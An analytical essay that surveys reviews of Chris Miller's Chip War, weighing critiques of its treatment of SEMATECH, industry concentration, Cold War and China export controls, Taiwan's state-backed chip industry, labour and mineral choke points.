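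In the late 1980s the US government, alarmed by Japan's lead in memory chips, helped pay for SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies. Miller's account stops in 1990, when its first chief executive, Robert Noyce, died. But SEMATECH lasted more than 20 years and later took part in an industry-wide effort that cut the time between generations of chipmaking machines from three years to two. After 1994 chip prices fell faster than ever, and American firms overtook Japan's again. Miller credits Micron, an Idaho company that entered the memory business in the late 1970s. Flamm calls this implausible because most of the growth in American chip sales in the 1990s came from chips other than memory, such as microprocessors.

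How much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery is harder to determine, and a short review can't settle it. But SEMATECH is an obvious precedent for the research money in the CHIPS Act, and Miller offers little help to officials who want to know whether such spending works.

Flamm also complains that Miller doesn't notice how concentrated the industry has become, and gives these figures:

| Year | Producers | Cost of a leading-edge production line |
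|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 17 American makers of integrated circuits | about $1 million |
| 2001 | about 36 leading-edge makers worldwide | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 3 leading-edge makers worldwide | about $15 billion |

The 1965 figure covers only American firms, so the safest comparison is between the last two rows. The cost of a production line rose about sevenfold after 2001, and eleven out of every twelve competitors dropped out. Cost alone can't explain why they left, because it had already risen 2,000-fold between 1965 and 2001, and dozens of companies could still afford to compete. Presumably their sales had grown fast enough to pay for the plants. Experience also protects the leaders, because a company's cost per chip falls as its cumulative output grows, so a latecomer starts with higher costs than they have.

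Miller does describe how concentrated the chip industry is. Rahul Varman, in the Monthly Review article *What Do We Learn about Capitalism from Chip War?*, learned from the book that three companies make most of the world's logic chips and three make most of its short-term memory. But Miller doesn't explain why so few firms are left. The explanation has practical consequences, because a government can't remove a choke point that rests on scale and decades of practice just by paying for one factory.

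It would also have improved the Soviet chapters. Miller blames the Soviet decision to copy Western chips on one powerful bureaucrat's poor judgement. But Flamm points out that private companies also tried letting others pay for research and then copying the results, and they usually did badly too.

In *Chipperdämmerung*, the most hostile of the reviews, Goldman (2023) points out that Miller never mentions CMOS, the technology that made small, fast and energy-efficient chips common. In the mid-1970s the Defense Department paid for CMOS chips that let radar on American fighters detect aircraft below them.

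The best defence of Miller is that he was writing about national security, and Flamm himself calls *Chip War* the first book-length history to focus on the security case for chip policy. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted more about IBM or learning curves, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the chips in a fighter's radar or most of the story of SEMATECH, which the government subsidised on security grounds. The Chip Letter, a newsletter by a writer who already knew almost all the history, found the book light on software and companies' commercial motives but saw no great "sins of omission". Grimes (2022), in *Chip War. a book review*, found Miller's interest in people refreshing after the "often-tortuous" theories of academics.

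### Moscow and Beijing

Flamm also pointed out an apparent contradiction in Miller's argument. On page 144, Miller argues that people overstate how much Western export controls slowed the Soviet Union. On page 303, writing about China, he says that export restrictions "could also be a devastatingly powerful weapon".

Part of the answer is in the same review. As chips became harder to make, chip companies came to rely on separate suppliers for their machines and materials, so a country that wanted to copy them had to import more items. That gives the governments controlling those exports more to block. But it wouldn't help them much if every item had several sellers, since a buyer refused by one company could try another.

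That happened to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom's lessons, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, and the Soviets used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. ASML has no competitor that could sell EUV machines in its place. Its staff also stay on site to maintain each machine, as Varman notes, so even a smuggled one would be hard to keep running. The longer list of suppliers therefore doesn't explain the difference without the concentration that Flamm treats as a separate complaint.

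The target also changed. The Soviets obtained a great deal of Western technology but struggled to use it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how Soviet plant managers made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Export controls can only deprive a country of technology it could have used. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, so a ban harms them more, at least at first. But that ability also makes them more likely to find a way around the ban, so "devastatingly powerful" is a risky description over the long run.

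Miller may also be too dismissive of the Cold War controls. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of them estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Soviets also weren't always as backward as the book suggests. In the mid-1980s the National Security Agency found bugs in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow, and Flamm reports that the advanced circuits inside impressed its engineers. The best Soviet chips apparently went to the military and the spies, while civilian industry got worse ones.

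Sorin Krammer, reviewing the book for the *Journal of International Business Policy*, read Miller in nearly the opposite way. He understood Miller to be saying that the bans on China, unlike those on the Soviets, would probably fail and at best delay it. If two specialists can disagree this much about what Miller thinks, he should have been clearer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Miller as saying that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears", which is closer to Krammer's reading.

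### An American point of view

The Chip Letter's friendly review describes *Chip War* as written "from the perspective of a US policymaker". Its author found this focus unsurprising, but he felt the whole story heading towards the question of what the United States should do about China and Taiwan. *Building Semiconductor-Centered Relations in International Affairs*, a review in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, says Miller treats gaps in American control "strictly from the US perspective", when many other countries see opportunities in them. Gallagher, the US Air Force major who recommended the book to military decision-makers, also wrote that Miller "picks a side" and could have said more about why Xi Jinping wants Taiwan.

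Other readers were happy with how Miller treats Asia. Demetri Sevastopulo, in the Financial Times, praised the book's detailed account of the industry's ups and downs in the Asian countries that control much of the supply chain. John West, who teaches in Tokyo, made no complaint about American bias in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. This praise doesn't really answer the charge, because a history can cover Asia at length and still be organised around American worries. The coverage is also uneven, with gaps on Europe and South Korea, and Paul Squatrito, in *St. Antony's International Review*, wanted more about India.

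The most useful objections come from Taiwan. Lin Hong-wen, a journalist who has covered chips there since 1993, began writing his own history in 2022 because he thought books like Miller's lacked a view from inside the industry. In ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*, Lin, who had a competing book to sell, said that other books "didn't mention Taiwan's development". This is unfair to Miller. Morris Chang is a main character in *Chip War*, and AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry* (2023) notes that its last chapter is called "The Taiwan Dilemma".

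Still, Lin supplies the kind of detail about government support that Flamm found lacking in Miller's book. Taiwan licensed its first chip technology from the American company RCA and sent 40 to 50 people there to learn it. They came back to a government research institute, ITRI, which ran a commercial production line as well as a laboratory. TSMC and its local rival UMC both grew out of ITRI, and Taiwan's personal computer makers became customers of the new industry.

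Arrian Ebrahimi, who interviewed Lin for ChinaTalk, remembered Chang making the opposite complaint to Miller, that the book overstated the government's role. Ebrahimi thought the government's help had been substantial, and the evidence supports him, since the state put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital.

Lin cares about this because he thinks it is dangerous for governments to subsidise chips without understanding how Taiwan succeeded. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted Taiwanese companies to make half of the American market's chips in the United States. When the English edition of Lin's book came out in October 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported him as saying that this would be hard to achieve within ten years because of differences in talent and culture. An American official could learn from *Chip War* why Taiwan matters and still underestimate how hard it would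 be to reproduce Taiwan's success.

Varman, who teaches in India, makes the strongest case that Miller's standpoint affects his explanations. Miller blames Japan's decline in chips on "government backed overinvestment" and doesn't mention the Plaza Accord, the 1985 agreement that drove up the yen and made Japanese exports more expensive. The accord deserved a mention, but it can't have crippled the industry quickly, because Japan still accounted for half of the world's investment in chip manufacturing in 1990.

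Varman also objects that Miller treats American wars too casually. Miller calls Vietnam a "successful testing ground" for combining electronics with explosives and celebrates the chip's role in the 1991 Gulf War, although the Washington Post reported at the time that many American bombs had probably missed. Varman also faults Miller for ignoring American strategists who would destroy TSMC's plants to keep them from China. This objection is weaker, because the article Varman cites, by David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued against making that threat and came out seven months after the hardcover.

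Chinese readers have the most obvious reason to object to a book about their country's weak points. In the preface to the Chinese edition, available in English as Tech Life Guide's *Preamble to War on Chips*, a Chinese admirer calls the book "wonderful" but expects Chinese readers to have "more complex emotions" about it. A preface is meant to help sell the book, so many of those readers were probably more critical than this suggests.

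*Chip War* is written from an American standpoint, but it isn't a nationalist book. Krammer read it as a persuasive case against self-sufficiency, which has repeatedly failed in this industry. Miller was still making this argument in late 2025, when he told Focus Taiwan that the American chip industry would always work with those of Japan, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan (*Taiwan needs to compete in whole value chain not only in chips*).

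### Mines, electricity and workers

Stevens, who otherwise admired the book, said that further analysis would need to cover the mining of raw materials for chips, the energy that trillions of chips consume, and the industry's use of race and gender to find cheap labour. Squatrito also found that the book mentions environmental harm only briefly.

Miller provides his critics with more material on labour. Goldhammer, in *Chip Shots*, and Varman both drew on his account of companies that hired women and avoided unions, then moved to Hong Kong and Singapore for lower wages. Miller presents these practices as ways the industry cut costs. Varman wanted him to be angrier about them, and also objected to a passage that quotes American workers on a Japanese foreman's supposed devotion to his company.

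Mining mattered even to the book's own argument about choke points. Miller wrote that Beijing had done little to retaliate against American restrictions and seemed to accept being a "second-rate technology player". In July 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used to make chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules. By August the administration had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. China had a choke point of its own, and the book might have prepared readers for it by saying more about where chips' raw materials come from.

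### Holding China back or spurring it on

In his *Foreign Affairs* review, Eichengreen points out that Miller reaches no conclusion about whether American controls would hold back China's chip industry or instead provoke Beijing into supporting it more heavily or using force against Taiwan. Miller did at least raise the question, which already applied to the controls in force when he was writing. Goldhammer notes that Miller quotes the analyst Dan Wang, who argued that American restrictions had "boosted Beijing's quest for tech dominance". Goldhammer agrees with Wang and recalls that Britain tried to keep its textile technology to itself until Samuel Slater took his knowledge of the machines to America.

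The evidence on whether American restrictions work is mixed, sometimes even for the same company. Huawei's profit fell by 69% in 2022, mainly because of the restrictions, but it raised its research spending to $23.5 billion, according to Varman. In September 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese foundry SMIC. The October 2022 controls were supposed to keep the equipment for making such chips out of Chinese plants, though SMIC could have used machines it already had.

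*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports that Chinese chipmakers have been short of equipment and get too few usable chips from their production lines. It is still pessimistic about the controls overall, because Chinese companies obtain banned technology through third countries and loopholes and, unlike the Soviets, can build on it. Washington responded in October 2023 by requiring licences for exports to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 by adding 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. The paper predicts that a longer list will be harder to enforce and that allies will grow less willing to help, as they did under CoCom.

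Some reviewers doubt that advanced chips are the right target. Goldman argued that China can already make the older chips its missiles need, so the controls would not help defend Taiwan in the near future. Miller's 2024 testimony to Congress partly supports this, since he said that weapons depend on older chips too. In Sinification's *Why China Is Winning the Chip War*, the Chinese analyst He Pengyu argues that Beijing should give older chips more priority because carmakers and other manufacturers rely on them.

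Lohn reported in April 2026 that China was not buying the AI chips Washington now allowed. This is the most recent evidence, and it fits Wang's argument that restrictions push China towards self-reliance. But Xi was already warning in 2016 about companies that depended on foreign components, so Beijing might have turned the chips down even if Washington had never restricted them.
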